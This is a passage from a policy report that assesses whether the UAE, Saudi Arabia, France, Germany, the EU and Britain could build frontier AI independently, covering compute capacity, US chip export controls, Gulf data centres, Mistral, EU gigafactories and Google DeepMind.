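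The first 200 megawatts would power about 253,000 H100-equivalents. The full gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects around January 2028, would power about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster and OpenAI will use it. The May 2025 deal allowed up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips into the UAE each year, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that G42 would keep 20% of them for its own cloud and data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

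G42's 20% would be 100,000 chips a year. With the chips on sale in late 2025, that would be between 250,000 and 360,000 H100-equivalents, at most 7% of what OpenAI was on course to add in 2026. Because the 20% is a share of chips, it can't be used to work out how much of Stargate UAE's computing time Emirati users will get. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the best models. They would be customers of those models, and someone else would still decide what to train.

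### HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia launched an AI company, HUMAIN, in May 2025 as a subsidiary of its main sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN aims to have 6.6 gigawatts of data centres within a decade, and some of that capacity is already running. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that HUMAIN was serving customers on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. HUMAIN, AMD and Cisco plan to add as much as 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach 1 gigawatt by 2030.

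So far, HUMAIN's business is mostly renting computing capacity to other companies. In October it announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, about 27,000 chips, with the first due by the end of 2026 and newer models in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, which leaves about 11,000 chips for everyone else. Another foreign company, the cloud provider Nebius, is the first customer for HUMAIN's planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

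In January 2026 a Saudi state fund and HUMAIN signed a non-binding framework for up to $1.2 billion in financing. But the loans they signed in November total at most $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The larger loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations and grid connections that could serve a gigawatt. The smaller one pays for chips that would use about 25 megawatts. Building the grid first makes some sense, because Saudi Arabia can do that without anyone's permission.

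### Why one ranking puts the UAE second in the world

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 23.1 million H100-equivalents for the UAE, second only to the United States, and ranks Saudi Arabia third. The ranking almost certainly includes planned sites. The UAE total can't all be working hardware, because companies had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The same page lists 188,000 chips for the UAE, so each would have to match 123 H100s, but the best chips on sale matched only two or three. The page also lists 400,000 H100-equivalents for China, about a fifth of the estimate earlier in this report.

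| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 gigawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus | 6.6 gigawatts within a decade |
| Licensed to the national company | Up to 35,000 Nvidia chips in November 2025; no licence needed for G42 since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia chips in November 2025 |
| Delivered | Unclear | Some AMD chips; Nvidia deliveries unclear |
| Operating in late 2026 | None at the campus as of mid-November; older and smaller sites elsewhere | An AMD system of unstated size |

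The third row matters most for a solo program and is the hardest to fill in. For example, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) covers an expansion that includes a data centre in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may never reach the Gulf.

### What Washington got for the chips

Both countries have needed American permission to import advanced chips since 2023, and it came slowly. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the first licences after the May 2025 deal covered only sites that American companies run in the UAE and excluded G42. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws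 Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that this would fill about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in each country. HUMAIN had talked about buying as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips.

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them and set a delivery timetable, because chips lose value while paperwork delays them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the American company also had to meet "very strict conditions" for its chips in the UAE, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

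Some of the arrangements are public. By April 2026 G42 was running what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a controlled setting for American technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", which presumably means a shared view of what happens in the data centres. If so, the US government would learn of any misuse of the chips fairly quickly.

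The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. G42 had already begun cutting those ties in 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it on condition that it drop Huawei and other Chinese partners, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Saudi Arabia has so far avoided such a condition, and its 5G network still uses Huawei equipment.

The UAE's third concession was a promise to match investments at home with equivalent ones in American AI infrastructure, on top of a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the Abu Dhabi cluster and Emirati investment in American Stargate sites as two parts of one agreement. Much of this money goes through MGX, an investment company that G42 set up with one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds. MGX helped found Stargate and owns shares in OpenAI and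 Anthropic.

In July 2026 the United States eased its AI chip export rules for the UAE. The Emirati government, G42 and American companies there no longer need a licence for the chips, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the change recognized Emirati support for American security interests, including the campaign against Iran. Chris McGuire, an export-control analyst, warned that the UAE could become "a backdoor for China" and that the sales would worsen the US chip shortage, according to The Edge Singapore.

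The United States has eased its export controls on the UAE, but it could easily reverse the change. The new rule widened the exceptions to the licence requirement but kept the requirement in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that exporters can use the exception for AI chips only if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities. The US government could therefore stop sales to G42 by removing it from that list.

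### Falcon, K2 Think and the Arabic models

Abu Dhabi came closest to the frontier in 2023. That September, its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time, though weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The institute trained it in Amazon's cloud on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s. Those chips have the computing power of about 1,300 H100s, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A government institute can no longer reach a similar position by renting chips.

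K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university launched in 2025 with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras, was a more modest project. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's R1 from earlier that year. The team started with Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further to reason. This takes skill, and small models can do well at mathematics, but Alibaba had already paid for the most expensive part, which was training the original model.

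The Arabic models have a different purpose. HUMAIN took over ALLaM from the Saudi government's AI authority, and Qatar's Fanar project builds several specialized models. Models trained mostly on American or Chinese text can misrepresent Arab institutions and customs, which matters in schools and ministries. A good Arabic model could be worth having even if it lagged years behind the frontier in other respects, but building one isn't much evidence that its makers could catch up with OpenAI.

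The UAE and Saudi Arabia are recruiting more successfully than the models suggest. The Boston Consulting Group tracked 208,000 international moves and found that the UAE attracted about 6% of them, the third-largest share, and Saudi Arabia about 3%. Alexander also cites an index in which the two countries together have 1.1% of the world's AI workforce, well above their share of its population. Low taxes and long-term visas help. But these figures cover a broad range of workers, and the few who have trained very large models can find higher pay and far more chips in California. Most recruits would also be migrants, who make up over 90% of the UAE's population, and would be free to leave the Gulf again.

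### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Banking and payments failed in parts of the region, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. The Amazon systems that served Gulf banks were also processing targeting data for the American military, which Iran used to justify the attacks. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

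*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources, describes how the war led the UAE to replace most of its planned single-site campus with a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, facilities inside mountains for military data, and interceptors against drones and missiles. The first gigawatt should go ahead roughly as planned, at a site near an air base that Iran has attacked. G42 said work was on schedule, and Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost.

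Scattered sites are safer, but they make it harder to train one large model, because training works best when the chips are close together. Scattering affects running finished models for customers much less, so the new design suits a country that rents out computing better than one that trains its own frontier model.

Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. According to CSIS, the closure cut the combined export capacity of four oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, by about 6.7 million barrels a day. Goldman Sachs projected that a long conflict could shrink the Saudi economy by about 3% and the Emirati one by 5%. Alexander notes that higher oil prices might improve the budgets of some Gulf states, at least those that can still ship their oil. Epoch AI expected in April that a long Hormuz crisis would slow data-centre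 construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-up of compute.

CSIS suggests that foreign engineers and executives will reconsider living in the Gulf, and that boards will struggle to approve ten-year projects within range of Iranian missiles. Soliman (2026) argues against moving AI work out of the region in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*. So far investors have mostly stayed, and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, confirmed its $20 billion data-centre venture with Qatar. The war's largest effect on chips may have been favourable, since it helped the UAE get the July easing. The war also made the UAE more dependent on American military protection.

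### If the UAE seized the data centres

If the UAE left a joint project, announced its own frontier program and lost American support, its police could enter Stargate UAE within an hour. But OpenAI and Oracle would hold the passwords and encryption keys, and could erase their models remotely before anyone stopped them. Emirati engineers would have to wipe the machines, reinstall the software and rebuild the network settings, probably without many of the foreign specialists who ran the site. This might take weeks or months rather than years, because G42 has experience with large clusters.

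The chips would then work much as before. Nvidia's existing software would keep running after support ended, but security fixes and other updates would stop. Spare parts would run out sooner, especially for the cooling and networking equipment that suppliers customize for each generation of chips. If a tenth of the remaining hardware failed each year and nobody could replace it, about 81% would be left after two years.

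After a seizure, the UAE would fall behind far more from not adding chips than from chips breaking down. If it seized the first 200 megawatts at the end of 2026, it would have compute equal to about 3.6% of OpenAI's at that time. If OpenAI's compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, that figure would fall to about 0.6% in two years, even if no chip failed. Waiting for the full gigawatt would help only a little. It would equal about 11% of OpenAI's compute in January 2028 and less than 2% two years later.

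Seized chips could still run open-weight models for hospitals, ministries and the army, possibly for five years or more. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this kind of control, over running models rather than training them, within reach of many states. The UAE could get it far more cheaply with the chips G42 already buys for itself. Even without a break with the United States, hosting gives a government limited control, because American law can compel American operators to hand over records of what users asked, wherever the servers are.

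Seizing the chips would also put Emirati wealth at risk. Investors from the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait held $860 billion of American shares in November 2025, and Washington could freeze those belonging to a state that seized chips. The investments that helped secure access to the chips therefore also discourage seizing them. Saudi Arabia would have less need to seize chips, because HUMAIN is the buyer of its chips, but it too would lack replacements.

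### Buying from Huawei instead

A Gulf state that broke with Washington would presumably turn to China. Huawei offered chips to the region in 2025, but so few that some American officials took the offer as a sign of how little it could supply. Chinese developers want all the chips Huawei can make. If Huawei sent a tenth of its 2026 output to the UAE, that would be about 88,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what the United States licensed to G42 in a single decision in November 2025. Beijing might accept that loss to its own developers for a diplomatic victory, but it would be unlikely to do so every year.

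Saudi Arabia has kept more of its links to Huawei than the UAE has, and could probably switch to Chinese technology with less disruption. China can supply both countries with good models much more easily than with chips. The UAE's K2 Think, for example, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models give both countries a decent fallback for everyday AI if American companies withdraw, though China could stop publishing its best ones.

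### What the Gulf can bargain with

Neither state can credibly threaten to build frontier AI alone, but the UAE has a valuable alternative to a joint project that excludes the United States. It could return to its American deal, with licence-free chips for G42, early access to OpenAI's models and shares in several leading developers. A project of middle powers would have to offer the UAE something better. If the United States were in the project, the UAE's alternative would depend on a member it was bargaining with, so threatening to leave would give it little leverage.

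The Gulf states can also withhold money. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that without Middle Eastern capital "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". This need for capital gave Gulf funds some power over individual developers. They have less now, because Anthropic's sales have multiplied and SpaceX sought about $75 billion in a single share offering. Losing Gulf money would hurt a joint project of poorer governments much more. All the Gulf states together exported $313 billion of capital in 2024, and even a tenth of that each year would cover a substantial part of a $500 billion budget spread over several years.

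The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building rival AI companies and campuses, and both are asking the same American suppliers for chips. They could get a better price if they acted together, as they sometimes do with oil.

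## France, Germany and the European Union

If any middle power could build frontier AI on its own, the European Union looks like the best candidate. It has a company that trains large models from scratch, Mistral, which started in Paris in 2023. The Gulf states can pay for data centres but rely on foreign companies for the best models. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts the Union's economy at about €18 trillion, or 17% of world output.

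### Mistral

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. This was the largest equity round ever raised by a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was valued at about half as much a year earlier. But €3 billion would cover only about 25 days of OpenAI's planned compute spending. xAI is a closer comparison because it started in the same year as Mistral. The AI division that now includes xAI spent $12.7 billion on capital investments in 2025, almost four times what Mistral raised, and still didn't take the lead.

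No government controls Mistral. Samsung led its €3bn funding round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of the co-leads, the Scaleup Europe Fund, as the European Commission's. Other investors included Luxembourg, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia, funds managed by BlackRock and several American venture capital firms. To turn Mistral into a national program, the French government would have to persuade these shareholders or override them by law, and Nvidia designs the chips the program would need.

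Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, on a campus in Paris, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The largest data centre in the EU today is about a quarter as powerful as a site with 100,000 leading chips would be, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. Mistral's site therefore has the computing power of at most about 25,000 such chips, or 60,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, around 1% of what OpenAI was on course to have at the end of 2026. Mistral can rent more computing power, mostly from American companies.

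Mistral can't yet pay for a much larger fleet of chips from its sales. Negele and colleagues put its revenue at $30 million for 2024 and give a forecast of $60 million for 2025, when OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year. Mistral has grown since then and now has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. Even revenue of twenty times the 2025 forecast would be only about 2% of Anthropic's in the summer of 2026.

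Negele and colleagues put Mistral's models 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones in 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral's Magistral Medium scored 75.3%, compared with 85.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It also cost more to use than DeepSeek's model. The lag of Mistral's more recent models, which include Medium 3.5 and Small 4, is harder to estimate. A year is a reasonable guess, because Mistral builds its business on open-weight models, and even the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 7 months.

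Mistral lags the leaders by about a year, which is quite impressive on so little money. It is a good fast follower, probably the best outside the United States and China. But keeping pace gets harder as the leaders' budgets grow, and so far Mistral hasn't closed the gap.

### What governments have committed

In February 2025 the European Commission, the Union's executive, announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion for AI. Only €7 billion of that is new public funding, according to Negele and colleagues. Actual spending is hard to check. *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), by the European digital policy group Open Future, found that the Union scatters AI money across many budget lines and has no consistent way of labelling it.

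The largest part of the plan is a set of up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing sites that companies would build with public support. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum size at 75,000 advanced chips for four of the sites and 100,000 for the other three. The planned budget is €30 billion, with €10 billion from governments and the rest from private investors. But the Union has committed only about €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states haven't agreed on.

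Governments won't pay to build the gigafactories either. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that they will promise to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing hardware. Builders therefore have to raise at least €4 billion to €5 billion per site first and find other customers for most of the capacity. The rules let American cloud companies be those customers and exempt their services there from some sovereignty conditions. In a dispute with Washington, a European government could count on only part of a gigafactory's capacity.

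National commitments are also smaller than the plans announced. France has announced plans for €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. When the gigafactory call opened, the French government committed to ordering €100 million of computing from a site in France, according to Agence Europe.

The schedule has slipped too. Bids were due by November 12, 2026, but in late October the deadline moved to December 3 because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids may not mean much, since companies often wait until the last few days. The next delay matters more. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the joint body that runs European supercomputing, moved the deadline for one of the two lots to February 4, 2027, so that member states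 could finish their budget procedures. Companies have shown interest, with Nokia, Telia and three others teaming up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, as Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. The plan gives the winners 18 months to begin operations, so most sites will probably open in late 2028 at the earliest.

The Union's frontier AI initiative is much smaller. The Commission launched it in Berlin in November 2025, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, and followed it in February 2026 with a competition to train one large model. The competition seeks a model with over 400 billion parameters that could outperform the world's best, and offers computing power and support as the prize, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A consortium led by the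 Italian company Domyn won in June with a plan for an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, though well behind the frontier, has about seven times as many parameters as the competition's minimum. Another public project, OpenEuroLLM, is training models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters.

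These models could serve speakers of Maltese or Estonian better than American models do. But the public money is too little and too thinly spread to prepare for a solo program, and the Commission's prize did not go to the European developer closest to the frontier.

### A gigafactory next to Colossus 2

When the Commission set its target of 100,000 chips in early 2025, the largest cluster in the world had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. The table compares the plan with SpaceX's Colossus 2, one of the largest sites now running. It assumes that the gigafactories will use chips on sale in late 2025 and need the power per chip implied by the American licences for the Gulf.

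| | One large gigafactory | All seven | Colossus 2, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 600,000 | Equal to 310,000–450,000 of the same chips |
| H100-equivalents | 250,000–360,000 | 1.5–2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| Power | About 290 megawatts | About 1,700 megawatts | 946 megawatts |

At the end of 2028, all seven together would have about as much compute as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Better chips will be on sale by then, so the sites should be more powerful than the table shows. But competitors will also have more compute. In 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater campus should have almost eight times the power of a large gigafactory.

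The chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the builders access to hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. The letters might help with delivery dates, but they wouldn't stop the US government from requiring a licence.

### How much of the world's compute Europe will have

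Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the continent's share of world AI compute at about 5% today. It projects that the share will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to slightly over 5% in 2031. Europe's capacity would grow about tenfold, from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but after 2028 capacity in the rest of the world would grow faster.

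The forecast combines a world total and a European total. Europe 2031 estimates the world total at about 370 gigawatts in 2031. This is lower than an earlier projection by the AI Futures Project, on which it builds, because Europe 2031 expects a shortage of EUV machines to slow growth from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. The European total comes from a database of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. Europe 2031 assumes that companies will build most of these and that European policy will stay about as ambitious as it is now.

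Both assumptions may be wrong. Companies often cancel or shrink announced data centres, though they will also announce new ones before 2031. The starting point is uncertain too. World capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, and if it grows 2.2-fold during the year, Europe's 2 gigawatts will be 3% of the total. The database leaves out general-purpose data centres that hold some AI chips, which may explain part of the difference. A range of 3% to 8% is probably a safer estimate of Europe's share than any single figure.

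The forecast also counts compute by location, and its European total includes Britain and Norway. France would have nearly 8 gigawatts in 2031, or 37% of the European total and roughly 2% of the world's compute. Germany would have about 2 gigawatts, or 9% of the European total and roughly 0.5% of the world's compute. Some of this compute will be foreign-owned. According to Chatham House, France is working with Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX to build what should be Europe's largest AI campus.

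### Electricity, permits, capital and researchers

Industrial electricity cost 158% more in the EU than in the United States in 2023, according to Negele and colleagues, largely because Europe imports so much fuel. France is less exposed to fuel costs because nuclear plants provide about two-thirds of its electricity. Its net electricity exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 10 gigawatts, which is more than OpenAI expected to be using at the end of 2026. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023, and bottlenecks between national grids make it hard to run a large German site on French power.

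Slow permitting holds back European data centres more than high electricity prices do. A 290-megawatt gigafactory would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours a year, so an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost it around €130 million a year, or roughly 3% of what the site cost to build. Negele and colleagues put the average approval time for new data centres in Europe at 48 months. If a leading developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows almost fortyfold in that time. Governments could shorten the wait by using old industrial sites that already have large grid connections, as Europe 2031 suggests for Germany and Poland.

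Europe also has plenty of savings, but little of that money reaches AI companies. EU start-ups got about 6% of the world's venture funding for AI in the first half of 2024. EU pension assets equalled 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States. They still came to over €5 trillion, about as much as all the Gulf's sovereign funds manage. But a Gulf ruler can direct a fund to buy chips, while European pension money is spread across many funds, mostly in the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden, whose trustees have to put their members' retirement first.

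Germany has the most room to borrow, with public debt of about 63% of GDP at the end of 2024, compared with about 113% in France. In March 2025 the German parliament changed the constitution to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund and to exempt most defence spending from the debt limit. A government that treated frontier AI as defence spending could therefore borrow a great deal for it, though it would have to justify not spending the money on tanks and air defence.

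The EU trains many good researchers but loses a lot of them. In 2022 only about 8% of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe, while more than half worked in the United States. Several EU countries have more AI experts per person than the United States does, but they are scattered among many small hubs. Europe has fewer than two qualified candidates for every three vacancies for advanced AI engineers. American politics may help Europe recruit. In a 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, 75% of the American scientists who answered were considering moving abroad. However, people who answer such polls are probably unhappier than average, and few are likely to give up a Californian salary for a project with a tenth of the chips.

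### Could Europe do it if it chose to?

The optimistic view is that Europe lags in AI because its governments never made it a priority. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about €44 billion, or a quarter of one percent of EU GDP. Unlike China, Europe can legally buy the best chips. Mistral got within about a year of the frontier with very little capital, and xAI joined the top five developers by compute in under three years. The Union has also acted quickly in a crisis. In July 2020, about five months after Italy's first pandemic lockdowns, its leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion together.

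Europe 2031 describes an ambitious scenario in which Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15% of world compute and gets there by 2031, partly by using its place in the chip supply chain to obtain more American chips. That would take about 35 gigawatts more than the default forecast. At the Commission's minimum cost for a gigafactory, the extra capacity would cost about €600 billion over five years, or around 0.7% of GDP a year. The Union could afford that, although the true cost would be higher and private investors would have to provide much of the money.

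Chatham House, by contrast, argues that no middle power can feasibly match the scale and spending of the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise think that such states can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Europe's record so far supports this view. Negele and colleagues counted three notable European models in 2024, excluding those from Google DeepMind in London, compared with 40 American and 15 Chinese ones. Europe's share of world compute was 6% or 7% in early 2025 and has fallen since, even though InvestAI began that February.

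The first year is affordable, but later years would be harder to fund. If costs grow between 2-fold and 3.5-fold a year, matching OpenAI's compute budget would cost €175 billion to €540 billion in 2028, or 1% to 3% of EU GDP. The entire EU budget is about 1% of GDP. The pandemic fund was larger than the lower estimate, but it was a one-off, the money went to every member state, and the first payments took another year.

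The pessimists are more convincing for the next few years. Europe has the natural resources to build frontier AI, so a permanent limit seems unlikely. But 27 governments would have to put most of their AI money into one or two sites and one company, and most of them would get neither. The gigafactory plan instead spreads the money across seven sites in at least seven states. Each government has good reasons to want its own site, and perhaps only a sudden loss of access to American models would change their minds.

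### A French, a German and a European threat

France has the strongest individual case, with Mistral, spare nuclear power and a long history of paying for independence, most notably through its own nuclear weapons. But unlike a nuclear arsenal, which stays useful for decades, a frontier model is out of date within months. Keeping up with OpenAI would cost France at least €175 billion in 2028, about 6% of its GDP and around three times its defence budget, and it would still depend on American-designed chips. Its threat to leave a joint project and build alone is therefore not credible. It could instead run Mistral's models on French soil and accept being about a year behind. That fallback is good enough for France to reject very poor terms in a joint project, but not to expect especially good ones.

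A German threat to build alone is even weaker, despite the country's finances. Germany has no developer at Mistral's level, its electricity is expensive, and it would have perhaps 0.5% of the world's compute in 2031. Its money matters more within a joint project. Germany has the most room to borrow of any member, and the others could replace its researchers more easily than its funding, so it could bargain by holding back its contribution. The other members would worry more about France and Germany leaving together than about either leaving alone, since each has much of what the other lacks.

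The Union as a whole could pay for a serious attempt, but its threat to leave isn't credible in late 2026 either. A European program that started in 2027 would depend on American chips for years. Washington might hesitate to cut off the supply because of ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, but even a 25% risk of a cut-off made leaving unattractive in the worked example. The chance of success is also well below the 40% that the example started with. About 10% by 2030 seems generous, given that the Union has taken nearly two years to reach the bidding stage for its first large sites.

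The other members could also divide the Union. They might offer France a leading role for Mistral or promise a smaller state a data centre. Any government that accepted would have less reason to leave with the rest. A European threat to leave would be more believable if the member states had already pooled their money under one body that could act without asking each of them again. If they did that soon and met the 15% target, Europe would have about 55 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, about the same share of the world total as *Europe 2031* forecasts for China.

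## Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada trained many of the people behind frontier AI. Geoffrey Hinton and a few students at the University of Toronto did founding work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Google bought their start-up in 2013 and DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014. Both countries still have excellent researchers, but American companies employ many of the best. Britain has no developer of its own comparable to France's Mistral. Canada's nearest equivalent, Cohere, builds models for businesses and is far from the frontier.

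### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where its researchers work on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and on scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of the researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If the lab were British-owned, Britain would have one of the world's strongest AI developers.

DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent. Google reportedly paid about £400 million for it and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, Google's Californian AI lab. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021. A British government would probably find it even harder to get control of DeepMind by asking.

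Google doesn't publish where it trains each of DeepMind's models, but its largest known AI sites are in the American Midwest. Its data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, opened only in September 2025. Researchers at DeepMind's King's Cross office are therefore mostly using computers in another country, and Google can cut off their access.

### What ministers could take by law

Parliament can pass almost any law it likes, so the harder question is what ministers would actually have once they had used it.

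British ministers could block the sale of an AI company fairly easily. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them stop or undo takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI, and it covers software and ideas as well as shares. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But the act doesn't apply to deals completed before November 12, 2020, so they can't use it to undo Google's purchase of DeepMind. They could only use it to stop Google from selling DeepMind to a less acceptable buyer.

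Ministers have much less power over the staff. During the Second World War they could order people into particular jobs. The nearest modern equivalent, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is for emergencies such as war, terrorism and floods, and regulations under it lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Ministers have no ordinary power to stop an engineer from moving to California. Google has more control over staff than the government does, since DeepMind has reportedly used contracts that bar some British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year.

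Seizing the company is possible too. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law in one day that let ministers take control of British Steel's Scunthorpe works from its Chinese owner. A similar law could let them take over DeepMind's British subsidiary. But a model's weights, its trained parameters, are files of perhaps a few terabytes, and Google could delete any copies in Britain before the law passed. If ministers did get a copy, they would have a good model but nobody improving it, and they would have to adapt it to other hardware because Google's models run mainly on its own TPU chips.

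If Britain seized part of Google, the American response would probably cost the country more than the model was worth. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, notes that Washington has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Britain's digital tax is 2% of revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Nobody knows how the United States would respond to a seizure, but it would presumably go further than it has over digital taxes.

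### British public compute and the AI Security Institute

Britain's largest public AI computer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Its computing power is about a third of one percent of what Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. The government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, to about 110,000 H100-equivalents, which is under 2% of what OpenAI was on course to have by the end of 2026.

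Britain's Sovereign AI unit has up to £500 million to back British companies and research. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's AI sovereignty plan at £1.1 billion, or about 3% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling (2026) used freedom of information requests to show that Americans own more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund. Funding foreign-owned firms may be a reasonable way to create jobs, but it does little to help Britain build frontier AI on its own.

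The AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, is Britain's most unusual public asset. It has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and leading developers give it early access to their models, though only voluntarily. Testing a model is a different job from training one, but a government that can measure how good everyone's models are is harder to bluff. This matters in a bargain where members may misjudge each other's alternatives.

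For anything larger, Britain depends on private investment. Around the time of a 2025 technology agreement with Washington, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave pledged a combined £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure. Kirkwood reports that companies have since abandoned some of these pledges, including OpenAI's, and that the public largely opposes the construction. One of the bigger plans was a Microsoft site at Loughton, in Essex, with about 23,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to perhaps 58,000 to 83,000 H100s.

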